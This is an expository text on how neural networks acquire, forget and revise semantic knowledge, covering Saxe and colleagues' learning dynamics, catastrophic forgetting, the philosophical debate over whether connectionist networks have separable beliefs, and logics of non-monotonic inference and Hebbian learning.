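*Précis of semantic cognition* (2008) discusses why children and adults sometimes profess beliefs that seem to contradict their direct experience. A child may say that worms have bones, although no one has told her so and she has never seen a worm with bones. If learning only accumulated associations between things and their observed properties, such a belief should never arise.

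*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) analyses a network with two layers of connections and no nonlinear activation function. Its output is W₂·W₁·x, where x is the input and W₁ and W₂ are the weight matrices of the first and second layers. A network with a single weight matrix could compute the same outputs, but it would learn differently, because in the two-layer network the size of each change to W₁ depends on W₂, and vice versa.

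The mathematics starts from the table of correlations between items and properties. A singular value decomposition splits this table into modes:

C = Σ s·u·vᵀ

Each mode pairs a pattern over items, v, with a pattern over properties, u. The singular value s measures how strong that pairing is in the data. This is once more a sum of outer products, but each term is now a regularity that runs across many items, such as the difference between animals and plants. Learning leaves the patterns alone and changes only the strength a of each mode, which follows

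a(t) = s·e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀)

where a₀ is the strength at the start and τ sets the time scale. The curve is a sigmoid, which stays near zero for a while, rises steeply and levels off at s. The time a mode takes is about (τ/s)·ln(s/a₀), so a mode that is twice as strong takes roughly half as long. Broad distinctions account for more of the data than fine ones and have larger singular values, which is why the network learns them first. The solution assumes small random starting weights, a small learning rate and inputs that are nearly uncorrelated.

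A reduced version of their example has two items, canary and salmon, and three properties. Both animals can move, only the canary can fly, and only the salmon can swim. There are two modes. The first holds what the animals have in common and the second holds the contrast between them, and the first is √3, or about 1.73, times as strong. Once fully learned, they contribute these amounts to the outputs for move, fly and swim:

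| | Canary | Salmon |
|---|---|---|
| Common mode | (1, 0.5, 0.5) | (1, 0.5, 0.5) |
| Contrast mode | (0, 0.5, −0.5) | (0, −0.5, 0.5) |
| Sum | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 1) |

The network learns the common mode first, which raises its output for "can fly" when the input is a salmon. The contrast mode later cancels this increase. If both modes start at a thousandth of the contrast mode's final strength, the output rises from almost zero to about 0.35 and then returns to zero. With smaller starting weights, the contrast mode lags further behind the common mode and the peak approaches 0.5.

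All this time, every training example with a salmon has a target of zero for flying. The network moves away from that target because gradient descent reduces the total error over all items and properties. Before learning, the squared errors in the example add up to 4. Learning the common mode reduces this total by 3, even though it worsens the answers about whether salmon fly and canaries swim. Saxe and colleagues prove in general that such an error can't occur in a network with one layer of connections, where the modes all rise together.

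This analysis predicts that false beliefs should appear in the middle of learning even without false evidence. They should attribute to an item properties of its near relatives, and disappear with more of the same experience, without anyone correcting them. They should also be common, since they can arise wherever one mode raises a property for an item and another lowers it. How long a false belief lasts depends on how far apart the singular values are. However, an output of 0.35 is a weak belief, and the analysis doesn't explain why a child would assert it with confidence.

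The same theory limits which general facts a network can learn from noisy data. Saxe and colleagues consider a category of K₁ items that tend to share K₂ features, hidden among N₁ items and N₂ features. The network picks out the category only if

SNR × K₁K₂ / √(N₁N₂) > 1

where SNR, the signal-to-noise ratio, compares how often the features occur inside the category and outside it. With an SNR of 1, a category of 40 items and 40 features among 1,000 items and 1,600 features scores about 1.26, so the network can learn it. A category half that size in both respects scores about 0.32, and the network would miss it completely.

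### Catastrophic forgetting

In all of these experiments the network kept seeing the whole set of facts. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen showed in 1989 that a network can quickly forget old facts when it is trained only on new ones, in experiments reviewed in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999). They trained a backpropagation network on 17 sums that involve adding one until it answered all of them correctly, then trained it on 17 sums that involve adding two, without going back to the first set. Within one to five rounds of the new training, correct answers to the old sums fell from 100 to 20 per cent. Five rounds later the figure was 1 per cent, and by the fifteenth round it was zero.

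McCloskey and Cohen also repeated a classic human memory experiment with a network. In the original experiment, participants learn a list of word pairs, such as *locomotive–dishtowel*, and then a second list that pairs the same first words with new partners, such as *locomotive–banana*. When their recall of the second list stops improving, people can still recall more than half of the first. The network had extra input units to indicate which list it should answer from, but it still lost almost all of the first list before it got any answers on the second list right.

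The network forgets old facts because its storage is superposed, meaning that the same connections store many facts. The delta-rule update that moved Ana to Rome also reduced the margin for her brother because their keys overlapped. Here the network makes thousands of such updates, and nothing restores the old answers. Hidden layers increase the forgetting because training also changes the hidden patterns that later connections use as keys.

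A network can stop giving the right answer about a stored belief while its connection weights keep most of what it would need to recover that answer. Hetherington and Seidenberg measured how long a network took to relearn old material, and found that a network that seemed to have forgotten the material completely could often recover it very quickly. Later work found cases where the loss was deeper.

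Most early remedies reduced the overlap between hidden patterns. French's method increases the activation of the most active hidden units and lowers that of the rest, so that only a few units represent each item. This reduces forgetting when there aren't too many items. But the overlap also let the network extend its knowledge of robins to sparrows, and networks with sparse patterns generalise less well.

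McRae and Hetherington first trained a network on a random sample from a highly structured domain. Catastrophic interference disappeared when the network then learned more items from that domain, because the new items resembled the old ones closely enough that the network had to change little. A language model is in a somewhat similar position when engineers train it further, because it has already learned from a very large sample of text. This suggests it should forget less than McCloskey and Cohen's network did, at least when the new material fits the old, but results from small networks in regular domains can't establish how much it forgets.

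People seldom forget in this way, but French describes a possible case in rats. Rats learned to expect food after 40 seconds, then after 8 seconds, then after 40 again. The second switch took as long as the first, as though the rats had kept nothing from the original training. Rats that had learned both intervals together could later switch quickly between them.

### A fast store and a slow one

McClelland and colleagues took catastrophic forgetting as a clue to why the mammalian brain has two memory systems. Damage to the hippocampus, a structure deep in the temporal lobe, can leave a person unable to form lasting memories of new events or arbitrary facts. It also removes memories from the period before the damage, up to 15 years in some severe cases, while older memories survive. In two studies, rats whose hippocampus was damaged within a day of an experience performed at chance when tested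 on it, but rats damaged later did much better. A memory that only faded should get worse with a longer delay, so these results suggest that memories come to depend on other parts of the brain.

In their theory, the hippocampus stores a new experience at once, by large changes to its connections. It represents each experience with a small number of active neurons, so similar experiences overlap little. Part of a pattern of activity can later restore the rest, as in a Hopfield network. The restored pattern spreads to the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, where each replay changes the connections slightly. After many replays, mixed with other experience, the neocortex eventually stores the memory. Recordings from rats fit the idea of hippocampal replay, since hippocampal neurons that were active together while a rat explored tend to be active together again while it rests or sleeps. In 1995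 there was little direct evidence that such replay also restored patterns in the neocortex.

To show why the slow store has to be slow, McClelland and colleagues taught Rumelhart's fully trained network about penguins, birds that swim but cannot fly. In focused learning, they presented only the penguin facts, over and over. In interleaved learning, they mixed those facts with the original training set. They used the same learning rate in both conditions.

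The network learned about the penguin much faster with focused learning, but it began to treat all animals, and to a lesser extent plants, as swimmers that cannot fly. Its answers about other birds got much worse, while those about fish improved slightly, since a penguin can do everything that a fish can. Interleaved learning took far longer but did hardly any damage to the rest, because the network had time to adjust the patterns of related items to accommodate the exception. The alternating writes that repaired the answers for Ana and her brother worked on the same principle. Editing one fact in a language model risks the same kind of damage as focused learning, unless something protects the model's other facts.

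The theory also gives Hebbian learning and error-driven learning different roles. Synapses in the hippocampus strengthen when the sending neuron releases its transmitter while the receiving neuron is already excited, which is close to Hebb's condition. Drugs that block this process prevent rats from learning new places but leave earlier learning intact. The simulations of the neocortex use gradient descent, though McClelland and colleagues think any system that learns general structure by adjusting shared connections needs interleaving. When they wrote, researchers did not know which signals control learning in the neocortex.

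Because of this division, a person can accept a new fact much faster than they adjust their related beliefs. Someone told today that penguins cannot fly can repeat it tomorrow because the hippocampus has stored it. On this theory, their general knowledge of birds changes only over many replays, and until then the two stores may support different answers.

### Does this vindicate associationism?

Associationism is the view that minds learn by forming and adjusting associations in response to experience. By the late twentieth century, many philosophers and psychologists thought it too weak to explain language or reasoning. In *The New Associationism*, Rothschild (2026) argues that the success of deep learning (training networks with many layers) modestly vindicates associationism. His argument depends on whether AI systems are good models of human learning, which he leaves to psychology and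 neuroscience to determine.

Supervised learning is error-driven training on inputs paired with the correct outputs. Engineers have found ways to get these outputs from the data, so a teacher doesn't have to supply them. For a language model, the correct output is the next token in the text. An image generator learns to predict the noise that its designers have added to a picture. A chess program can learn to predict how promising a position is, using later positions and the final result as targets. In each case, gradient descent makes small corrections to the connection weights.

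Networks trained on their errors support the associationist ideas that the same learning mechanism works in very different domains and that learning proceeds by many small corrections. The Rescorla–Wagner model of 1972, an influential theory of how animals learn to expect food after a signal, is virtually identical to the delta rule, as Robert Rescorla noted.

One objection is that animals don't get labelled examples. The computer scientist Richard Sutton has said that supervised learning doesn't happen in nature. Rothschild thinks Sutton is probably right about supervised learning in its most literal form, but points out that an animal that predicts what it will sense next finds out a moment later whether it was right. There is also evidence that dopamine signals in the brain track errors in predicted reward, much as chess programs do.

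He qualifies this vindication of associationism. Training may be associationist, but the trained system can work through a problem in steps that look more like reasoning than conditioning. The networks' success also depends on architectural features, such as attention in transformers, that earlier associationists never imagined. A learning mechanism that works in every domain can still operate alongside innate, domain-specific structure, so its success doesn't show that all knowledge comes from experience.

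Rothschild's case supports an associationism based on learning from errors. None of his examples learn as Hebb's rule describes, which continues the older idea that things become associated because they occur together. Nearly all the knowledge he finds impressive also comes from networks with hidden layers, and Saxe and colleagues show how much those layers matter. Critics of associationism were right that a learner with one layer of associations could not come to believe that worms have bones, but adding a second layer, with the same kind of error correction, is enough to produce beliefs of that sort. The need for interleaving is harder to reconcile with a single mechanism. If McClelland and colleagues are right, gradual error correction can build up structured knowledge in a brain only with the help of another system that learns a single event quickly and keeps it separate from the rest.

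## Can a network hold one belief separately from the rest?

People ordinarily talk as if a person can gain or lose beliefs one at a time. For example, someone can forget where the car keys are and still remember everything else. It is hard to see how this could be true of a network with superposed storage, in which many facts share the same connection weights. In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) argued from this contrast that if human memory works like certain connectionist networks, there are no beliefs.

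The claim is conditional, and they did not try to show that memory does work like that. They expected some critics of connectionism to reverse the argument and say that people plainly have beliefs, so these networks must be bad models of people.

### Why there might be no beliefs

The argument treats everyday psychology as a theory, which philosophers call folk psychology. On this view, beliefs are things the theory posits to explain what people do, much as chemists once posited a substance called phlogiston to explain burning. Scientists often replace a theory without giving up the things it described. Copernicus showed that earlier astronomers were badly wrong about the planets, but not that planets didn't exist. Chemists did give up phlogiston, because nothing in the new chemistry resembled it closely enough. Ramsey and colleagues know of no general rule for when to give up the things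 a rejected theory described, and they accept that it comes down to judgment. To argue that beliefs are like phlogiston, they have to show that the networks contain nothing that could plausibly be a belief.

Their next premise is that folk psychology is committed to propositional modularity, the claim that beliefs are separate, meaningful states, each of which can cause behaviour or be gained and lost on its own. In their example, Henry forgets during a nap that his car keys are in the refrigerator, and forgets nothing else. He had to know a good deal about cars, keys and refrigerators to have that belief, but once he has this background, he can gain or lose the single belief separately.

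Two further examples concern which mental states cause an action or a conclusion. Alice wants to send some e-mail and to talk to her research assistant, and she believes she can do either at her office. She may go there only because she wants to talk to her assistant, even though the e-mail would have been reason enough on another day. Inspector Clouseau hears a butler claim that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service. If he concludes that the butler is lying, he may have relied on his belief about the hotel, the one about the train, or both. Ramsey and colleagues say that people ordinarily assume there is a fact about what the cause was in such cases.

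Older models of memory fit this assumption easily. In the semantic networks that psychologists built around 1970, each remembered proposition has its own node, with labelled links to the concepts it involves. Deleting one node removes one proposition, and a search through the network may finish without reaching the node for "cats have paws".

Ramsey and colleagues argue that connectionist models meeting three conditions have no separate states for individual propositions, and so nothing that the folk-psychological term "belief" could refer to. The models must spread information about each proposition over many connection weights, and their individual hidden units must not stand for anything recognisable. Their designers must also offer them as accounts of thinking itself, in competition with models like the semantic network, rather than as accounts of how neurons might carry out the processes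 those models describe.

### Networks A and B

They built a small example, Network A, with 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. Its task was to judge sixteen propositions about dogs, cats and fish, ten of them true and six false. Eight input units carried a code for the animal and eight a code for the attribute. Backpropagation adjusted the connection weights, along with the biases (constants added to each unit's summed input), until the output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one. Network B went through the same training with one proposition added, "Fish have eggs". These are some of the codes:

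| Proposition | Animal | Attribute | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs have fur | 11000011 | 00001111 | true |
| Cats have fur | 11001100 | 00001111 | true |
| Fish have gills | 11110000 | 00000011 | true |
| Fish have fleas | 11110000 | 00111111 | false |
| Fish have eggs (B only) | 11110000 | 11001000 | true |

Network A also gave correct answers about two propositions outside its training set, accepting "Cats have legs" and rejecting "Cats have scales".

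The connection weights of networks A and B differed in many places, and none of the differences corresponded to the added proposition. In a semantic network, adding the proposition would only have added a node. Ramsey and colleagues conclude that it makes no sense to ask where B stores the belief about eggs, or whether that belief played a part in a particular answer. They also argue that folk psychology treats people who believe that dogs have fur as a natural group, about whom one can make general, law-like predictions. Networks A and B both hold that information, and so would countless others with slightly different training sets, but in connectionist terms these networks are only "a chaotically disjunctive set".

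Backpropagation normally starts from random connection weights, so even two networks trained on the same sixteen propositions would usually end up with many different weights. The differences between A and B therefore reflect both the added proposition and the separate training, and the comparison can't show how much is due to each.

The codes also allow a much simpler way to add the belief. "Fish have eggs" turns on the first two attribute units. If every input unit connects to every hidden unit, eight weights lead from these two units to the hidden layer. Both units are off in all sixteen original propositions, so changing these weights can't affect the network's answers to them. The right eight values would give "Fish have eggs" exactly the same hidden activations as "Fish have gills", which Network A accepts as true. Changing eight of Network A's 68 weights could therefore add the new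 belief, and changing them back would remove it. This works only because "Fish have eggs" happens to use input units that none of the original propositions use, and training did not find this solution. But it means that a network of this kind can gain or lose a single belief, even if comparing A with B may suggest otherwise.

There is also some evidence against the claim about natural groups. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Laakso and Cottrell devised a way to compare activation patterns across networks with different structures. Networks trained on the same task had strongly similar patterns by this measure, even when their layouts differed. Networks with the same knowledge therefore share a feature that connectionists can describe in their own terms, though having a similar overall arrangement of patterns is not the same as sharing a specific belief, such as that dogs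 have fur.

### Activation patterns and dispositions

Ramsey and colleagues considered several replies to their argument, including that a network might code beliefs separately without this being visible. A word processor may scatter the parts of a sentence across a computer's memory, but someone who knew the system could still erase that sentence and leave the others alone. They conceded that such a hidden code would seriously undermine their argument, but said critics had to show that one was likely.

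A critic may also look for beliefs in the hidden activations. When Network A receives "Dogs have fur", its four hidden units take the values 21, 75, 73 and 12. Each proposition has its own set of four values, and the critic may say that the belief is the point these values define in four-dimensional space. Ramsey and colleagues answer that beliefs last, whereas an activation pattern exists only while the network is processing the relevant input. Most people have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, though they have seldom had that belief in mind. A network also has only one such pattern at a time, while a person has an enormous number of beliefs.

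This answer works against the proposal that all beliefs are activation patterns, but it is weaker as a general claim about networks. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one of the main objections to the argument is that feed-forward networks like A and B are too weak to explain even short-term memory. A transformer keeps the activations for earlier tokens, so many patterns are present at once.

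A better proposal is that a lasting belief is a disposition to produce the pattern. Even while processing something else, Network A is disposed to produce (21, 75, 73, 12) when it receives "Dogs have fur", just as a sugar cube is soluble while dry. This is close to the idea that a stored belief is a readiness to produce an active one. Ramsey and colleagues accept that such dispositions last, but deny that they are separate causes. The same connection weights underlie all of them, so nothing in the network could correspond to Clouseau using what he knew about the hotel but not what he knew about the train.

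Network A is a poor test for that difference because it judges each proposition in a single pass and never draws one conclusion from another. A network that worked in steps might first produce the pattern for "the hotel is closed" and then use it to reach "the butler is lying", without producing the pattern for "the train is out of service". The stored belief about the hotel would then have become active and the one about the train would not, which is the kind of difference Clouseau's case requires.

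Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, adds that it is unreasonable to demand a single account of lasting and momentary beliefs. Classical theories, in which the mind stores beliefs as inner sentences, don't meet this demand either. They cannot supply a sentence for everything a person believes, so they treat many lasting beliefs as dispositions. Egan says their defenders have failed to explain how such a disposition comes to play a part in reasoning.

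### Shared connection weights, separate effects

Forster and Saidel (1994), in *Connectionism and the Fate of Folk Psychology*, point out that the argument rests on the assumption that if the units and connections that encode one representation are active, every other representation encoded in them must be active too. They offer a counterexample, which Egan describes as a very simple distributed network in which one can add or delete a single representation.

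The four-input network described earlier can lose one of its two associations and keep the other, although both are spread over all four connections. Its connection weights are (0, 1/2, −1/2, 0). The first association contributed (1/4, 1/4, −1/4, −1/4) to them, and subtracting this leaves (−1/4, 1/4, −1/4, 1/4). The subtraction changes every weight and reduces the output for the first input from +1 to 0, but the output for the second input is still −1.

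When the second input arrives, the part of the connection weights that came from the first association adds (1/4) − (1/4) − (1/4) + (1/4) = 0 to the output. The first association therefore has no effect on the output, even though the network is using every connection that stores it. If the inputs overlap, an association can contribute to an answer without being its main cause, as the association for Ana's brother did when the cue was Ana.

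A critic could reply that orthogonal inputs give each association a separate channel, which amounts to local storage. That is mathematically fair, since a change of coordinates would put each association on its own axis. But people who say that Henry forgot one thing are not making a claim about coordinates. Hidden layers are a greater difficulty. Once the signal passes through a function f, the contributions no longer add up, and the effect of removing one association can depend on which others are present. The small linear case still refutes the general assumption that shared connections mean shared activity. People have to test whether the beliefs of a larger network can be separated in the same way.

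Egan's own objection is more general. She sets out the argument in four steps:

1. The network has no separate parts that represent individual propositions.
2. Therefore the representation of a particular proposition cannot play a causal role in what the network does.
3. Folk psychology says that particular beliefs do play such roles.
4. Therefore, if the best models of the mind are networks of this kind, folk psychology is false.

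She accepts the first step for many networks but denies that the second follows from it. A representation spread over much of a network could still have effects, and Ramsey and colleagues give no reason to think otherwise. She argues that a belief could be a cause even if connectionist theory had no use for the scattered structure behind it. Geneticists, for example, say that a particular gene causes sickle-cell anaemia. The gene's chemical structure may be of no special interest in biochemistry, which has its own categories and laws, but no one thinks this casts doubt on the gene's effects.

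The analogy shows that a cause at one level of description need not be a unit at the level below, but something at the lower level must still make the difference. A person with the sickle-cell gene differs chemically from a person without it, even if that difference may look untidy to a biochemist. If no change to a network, however scattered, corresponded to losing the belief about the hotel and keeping the one about the train, we would have little reason to say that only one of them had caused the conclusion.

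### Is common sense committed to modularity?

The replies so far accept that folk psychology makes some claim about inner causes. Egan thinks the claim is very modest. On the view she calls minimalism, people take beliefs to be internal states that are true or false and cause behaviour, but have no view about how the brain realises them. Children attribute beliefs competently by the age of six or seven, and she finds no evidence that they have opinions about whether causes inside the head must be separate structures. Folk psychology could still turn out to be false, but only in outlandish circumstances, for example if most "humans" were robots that Martian scientists operated by remote control.

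The philosopher Andy Clark went further in his book *Associative Engines*. Stich (1994) reviews the book in *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism* and reports that Clark's reply has two stages. Clark first argues that when ordinary people credit someone with a concept, they are crediting that person with an overall skill. The skill may rest on a collection of unrelated mechanisms whose unity is visible only to someone interested in the person's behaviour as a whole. Clark then follows Daniel Dennett on beliefs. For Dennett, anything is a believer if one can reliably predict much of its behaviour by assuming it has sensible beliefs and desires. Clark accepts the consequence that beliefs may not be causes in any straightforward way.

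A robot that looked up every response in a huge table would also meet that definition, so Clark adds two requirements in the second stage. A creature has a concept only if it can judge that it once misapplied the concept and sometimes has conscious experiences that involve the concept.

Stich answers that his cat almost certainly can't judge that it has misapplied a concept, and that many people in his family would be indignant to hear that it has no beliefs. His deeper complaint is that what ordinary people assume about belief is an empirical question, which philosophers have been trying to settle without gathering evidence. He includes himself, so the complaint also weakens the second premise of the argument he made with Ramsey and Garon. He is also not convinced that the existence of beliefs depends on what people think about them.

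Egan disagrees with views like Clark's about causes. When people say that a woman gave up smoking because she believed it was harming her health, they seem to mean "because" in the same way as when they say that a fire started because the wiring was overloaded. Egan also cites a large body of social psychology research on the causes people assign to behaviour, which counts beliefs and desires among them. This is better evidence than Clark offers, but it concerns whether people think beliefs are causes and doesn't settle whether they think beliefs are separate causes.

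Eric Schwitzgebel, who defends a dispositional account of belief, compares having a belief to having a personality trait. An extravert tends to enjoy parties, talk a lot and like meeting strangers, and no one supposes that a switch in the brain is set to "extravert". Similarly, to believe that a hotel is closed is to be inclined to say so, to look for a room elsewhere and to be surprised by lights in its windows. A person can fit this profile more or less well, so sometimes it is neither quite right nor quite wrong to say that they believe the hotel is closed.

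On this account, a network with superposed storage can still have beliefs, because any mechanism that produces the right profile is enough. Cases like Clouseau's are harder to handle, because he has the full profile for both beliefs and the profiles don't settle which belief led him to suspect the butler. A dispositionalist can say that there is often no fact about which belief was responsible, or that the fact concerns some process other than the beliefs themselves. Either answer gives up part of what Ramsey and colleagues took common sense to include, but people might give up that part and still talk about beliefs.

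### Coffee in a cup and coffee in a jar

Networks also raise a problem about the parts of beliefs, because they can represent the same part differently in different contexts. The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky described a network that represents coffee in various situations, such as in a cup, in a jar and with sugar. In each case, part of the activation pattern corresponds to the coffee, but that part changes with the situation, and the different versions have only a family resemblance. Clark notes that in Jeffrey Elman's network, which predicts the next word of a sentence, every occurrence of a word has its own internal representation.

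Superposed storage makes it hard to say which connection weights hold a belief. Because patterns of activity depend on context, it is also hard to say when two of them are the same belief, or are about the same thing. If the pattern for "there is coffee in the jar" changes with the conversation, no single pattern can be that belief, even while the belief is active.

Martin Davies based a second argument for eliminativism on this. Someone who learns that Oscar is a bachelor will conclude that he is unmarried, and will draw the same conclusion about Elmer. Davies holds that people ordinarily trace both inferences to a single state, the person's grasp of the concept of a bachelor, and that this state must take part in every inference involving the concept. A network that represents coffee with a different pattern in each situation appears to have no such state. Egan replies, in keeping with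 her minimalism, that people do credit one another with mastery of concepts but have no theory of what it consists of.

Different patterns can also have a common effect, so variation in one layer doesn't rule out a common mechanism in the next. Suppose the coffee patterns in three situations are (1, 1, 0), (0, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 1). No unit is active in all three. But a unit in the next layer that receives each activation through a connection weight of 1/2 gets a total input of 1 every time, and it can pass the same signal to whatever depends on there being coffee.

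Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that language models can meet Davies's requirements for tacit knowledge, which Davies had denied that neural networks could have. Tacit knowledge in this sense lies between explicit rules and mere conformity to a rule. A network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs correctly conforms to a rule about pointed and floppy ears, and equally to one about slit and round pupils, whether or not it uses either feature. Tacit knowledge requires an internal structure that produces the behaviour, with a common mechanism behind the cases that fall under the rule. Budding thinks there is convincing but preliminary evidence that some models have such structures, some of it from experiments that edit single facts in a transformer.

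### What to look for in a trained network

Propositional modularity combines two claims that call for different experiments. To test the first, which is about storage, an experimenter tries to change the connection weights so that the network loses one belief and keeps the rest. The change can involve eight connections or all of them, but the belief must be gone however the experimenter asks about it, and the network must no longer draw conclusions that depend on it. Some other beliefs should go too. In Egan's version of the Henry story, a man who forgets that he unplugged the phone must also forget that he unplugged something.

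Modularity would gain support if a network could lose "Fish have gills" and still accept "Fish have fins". The evidence would count against modularity if every successful removal also damaged logically unrelated beliefs, especially ones about similar things, as correcting Ana's city weakened the answer for her brother. A single success on a fixed list of questions is weak evidence. Network B has 73 adjustable numbers, including biases, and only seventeen propositions, so some combination of small changes will probably spoil one answer and spare the others. The removal must therefore give the same result on questions that the experimenter did not use to find it.

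Testing the claim about causes requires changing the activations while the network is drawing a conclusion. Removing a stored belief beforehand isn't enough, as Alice's case shows. If she had not wanted to see her assistant, she might still have gone to the office because of the e-mail, so her behaviour could have been the same without its actual cause. For a network in Clouseau's position, the experimenter would look for the patterns that correspond to the closed hotel and the cancelled train, then replace the hotel pattern with the one for an open hotel and keep the train pattern fixed. If the network no longer concludes that the butler is lying, the belief about the hotel caused the conclusion. If the same replacement makes no difference on another occasion, when the train pattern is active, the two beliefs can act separately. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*,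 Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) develop a general account along these lines, using causal abstraction, a theory of when a simpler causal model correctly describes a more complicated system, to explain what it takes for a network to carry out a given computation over representations.

The two experiments can give different results. One network might store the two beliefs separately, so that either could be removed without disturbing the other, but always use both together when judging the butler. In another, the connection weights might be so entangled that no one could remove the hotel belief alone, while the active patterns for the hotel and the train still had distinct effects on the network's conclusions. If Henry and Clouseau had networks of this second kind, Henry could not forget only where his keys are, but there would still be a fact about why Clouseau suspected the butler.

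## What does a Hebbian update do to a network's conclusions, in logical terms?

Logicians have studied which other beliefs a person should give up when rejecting one, and some have applied related logics to neural networks. We can use these logics to describe exactly how Hebb's rule changes a network's conclusions, and to determine whether a rule that only strengthens connections can ever make the network give one up.

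### Belief revision and cancelled conclusions

The standard theory of belief revision is the AGM framework, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson. It represents beliefs as a set of sentences, K, that contains all its logical consequences. Nobody holds that many beliefs, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision*, following the philosopher Isaac Levi, describes the set as what a person is committed to believing.

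Beliefs can change in three ways in this framework. Expansion adds a sentence and its consequences and removes nothing. Contraction removes a sentence and enough others that the rest no longer imply it. Revision adds a sentence and removes whatever conflicts with it. Suppose someone believes that Ana lives in Lisbon and then learns that she does not. Expansion would produce a contradiction, from which every sentence follows, so revision is needed.

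An AGM revision has to satisfy eight postulates. For example, the result must contain the new sentence, and it must be consistent unless the new sentence contradicts itself. If the new sentence doesn't conflict with K, revision is the same as expansion. The postulates are meant to keep changes minimal, but they allow some drastic ones. "Full-meet" revision satisfies all eight, yet whenever the new sentence contradicts K, it keeps only that sentence and its consequences. After the news about Ana, it would leave no belief about where her brother lives. Aravanis (2025) notes in *Machine Learning as Iterated Belief Change à la Darwiche and Pearl* that the philosopher Hans Rott calls such revision amnesic.

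Other methods rank possible worlds, which are complete descriptions of how things might be, by plausibility. After the news, one believes whatever is true in all the most plausible worlds that fit the news. Dalal's method ranks a world by how many basic facts in it differ from the nearest world that fits K. A world in which only Ana's city is different ranks above one in which her brother's is different too, so one still believes that he is in Madrid.

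A ranking of this kind determines both what someone believes now and what they would believe if they learned something else. It therefore supports conditionals such as "if it is a bird, it typically flies". These conditionals are non-monotonic, meaning that a new premise can cancel an old conclusion, which never happens in ordinary deductive logic. Someone who hears that Tweety is a bird may conclude that Tweety flies, then withdraw that conclusion on hearing that Tweety is a penguin, although Tweety is still a bird.

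### Settling as inference

Balkenius and Gärdenfors pointed out in *Nonmonotonic inferences in neural networks* (1991) that a network with inhibitory connections can behave in the same way. They treat the input as the premise and the state into which the network settles as the conclusion. Because the network may otherwise settle into a state that drops part of its input, they "clamp" the input units, holding them at or above their given activation. In one of their examples, unit 2 excites unit 3, and unit 4 inhibits unit 3 more strongly. If units 1 and 2 are the input, unit 3 comes on. If the input also includes unit 4, unit 3 stays off, so the extra premise has cancelled a conclusion.

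They then checked which rules of non-monotonic logic hold in such networks. One important rule is cumulativity, which requires that adding a conclusion to the premises not change the other conclusions. It seemed to hold in almost all the networks they considered. In one exception, units 1 and 4 excite each other, so each follows from the other and, by cumulativity, both should have the same consequences. But unit 1 also excites unit 2, unit 4 excites unit 3, and units 2 and 3 strongly inhibit each other. Whichever of units 2 and 3 activates first suppresses the other, so the conclusion depends on where the activity started. Cumulativity did not fail in their simulations of networks that combine excitation and inhibition in a more biologically realistic way.

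Hannes Leitgeb turned these observations into theorems, first in 2001 and then more generally in 2003. *Nonmonotonic Reasoning by Inhibition Nets II* analyses networks that have no numerical connection weights. Units are on or off, and an inhibitory connection blocks an excitatory connection instead of acting on a unit. A unit is on if the input turns it on, or if an active unit excites it through an unblocked connection.

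His bird network has four units. Unit 1 excites units 2 and 3, and unit 4 blocks the connection from 1 to 2. Unit 1 represents a bird, units 1 and 2 together represent something that flies, units 1 and 3 something with wings, and units 1 and 4 a penguin. When the input is a bird, the network settles with units 1, 2 and 3 on, so it concludes that the bird flies and has wings. When the input is a penguin, the network settles with units 1, 3 and 4 on, so it concludes that the penguin has wings but doesn't conclude that it flies. The pattern for a penguin contains the pattern for a bird, because in this scheme a more specific description uses more units.

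In Leitgeb's version of the distinction, active beliefs are about the present situation and stored beliefs are general, such as the belief that birds normally fly. The stored beliefs depend on the layout of the whole network, but the connections in his model are fixed, so the network never learns.

His main result matches classes of network to logical systems that Kraus, Lehmann and Magidor had described in 1990:

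| Inhibition networks | System | Characteristic rule |
|---|---|---|
| Those that settle for every input that represents a sentence | C | Adding a conclusion to the premises leaves the other conclusions unchanged |
| As for C, but without cycles | CL | If several statements imply one another in a circle, they have the same conclusions |
| As for CL, but turning on more of the units that carry meaning never turns on another of them | P | If A and B each typically imply C, so does "A or B" |
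| As for C, but without inhibition | CM | A stronger premise keeps all the conclusions of a weaker one |
| As for P, but without inhibition | M | If A implies B, then "not B" implies "not A" |

Every network in a class obeys the rules of the corresponding system. Conversely, for any consistent set of conditionals that obeys those rules, some network in the class draws exactly those conclusions. The last two rows show how important inhibition is, since without it no premise can cancel a conclusion. However, the theorem establishes only that a suitable network exists, not whether any kind of learning would produce it.

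### Learning as a logical operation

*The Logic of Hebbian Learning* (Kisby, Blanco and Moss, 2022) added learning to this approach. Its networks have ordinary connection weights, positive or negative, but each unit is still either on or off, and activity runs only forwards. A state of the network is the set of units that are on. Prop(S), short for propagation, is the set of units that are eventually on if the units in S are the input, and it always includes S itself. "A typically implies B" is true of a network when Prop(A) contains all the units that represent B.

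The same three researchers, with Kisby now publishing as Schultz Kisby, obtained a much stronger result in 2024. Schultz Kisby, Blanco and Moss, in *What Do Hebbian Learners Learn?*, write [φ]ψ for "after the network learns φ, ψ holds". To learn φ, the network receives the pattern for φ as input, activity spreads, and Hebb's rule adds η to every connection between two active units. This repeats until the network's conclusions stop changing. The connection weights would go on growing, so it is only the conclusions that reach a fixed point. A sufficient number of repetitions is

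(t − |N|·m)/η

rounded up to a whole number, with a minimum of one. Here t is the threshold at which a unit turns on, |N| is the number of units, and m is the most negative total of inhibitory connection weights into any single unit.

A network with three units, for *bird*, *penguin* and *flies*, is enough to show the effect. The connection from *bird* to *flies* has weight 1, and the one from *penguin* to *flies* has weight −2. The threshold and the learning rate are both 1. If only *bird* is on, *flies* receives 1 and turns on. A penguin turns on both *bird* and *penguin*, so *flies* receives −1 and stays off. These weights therefore encode both the rule that birds fly and the exception that penguins don't.

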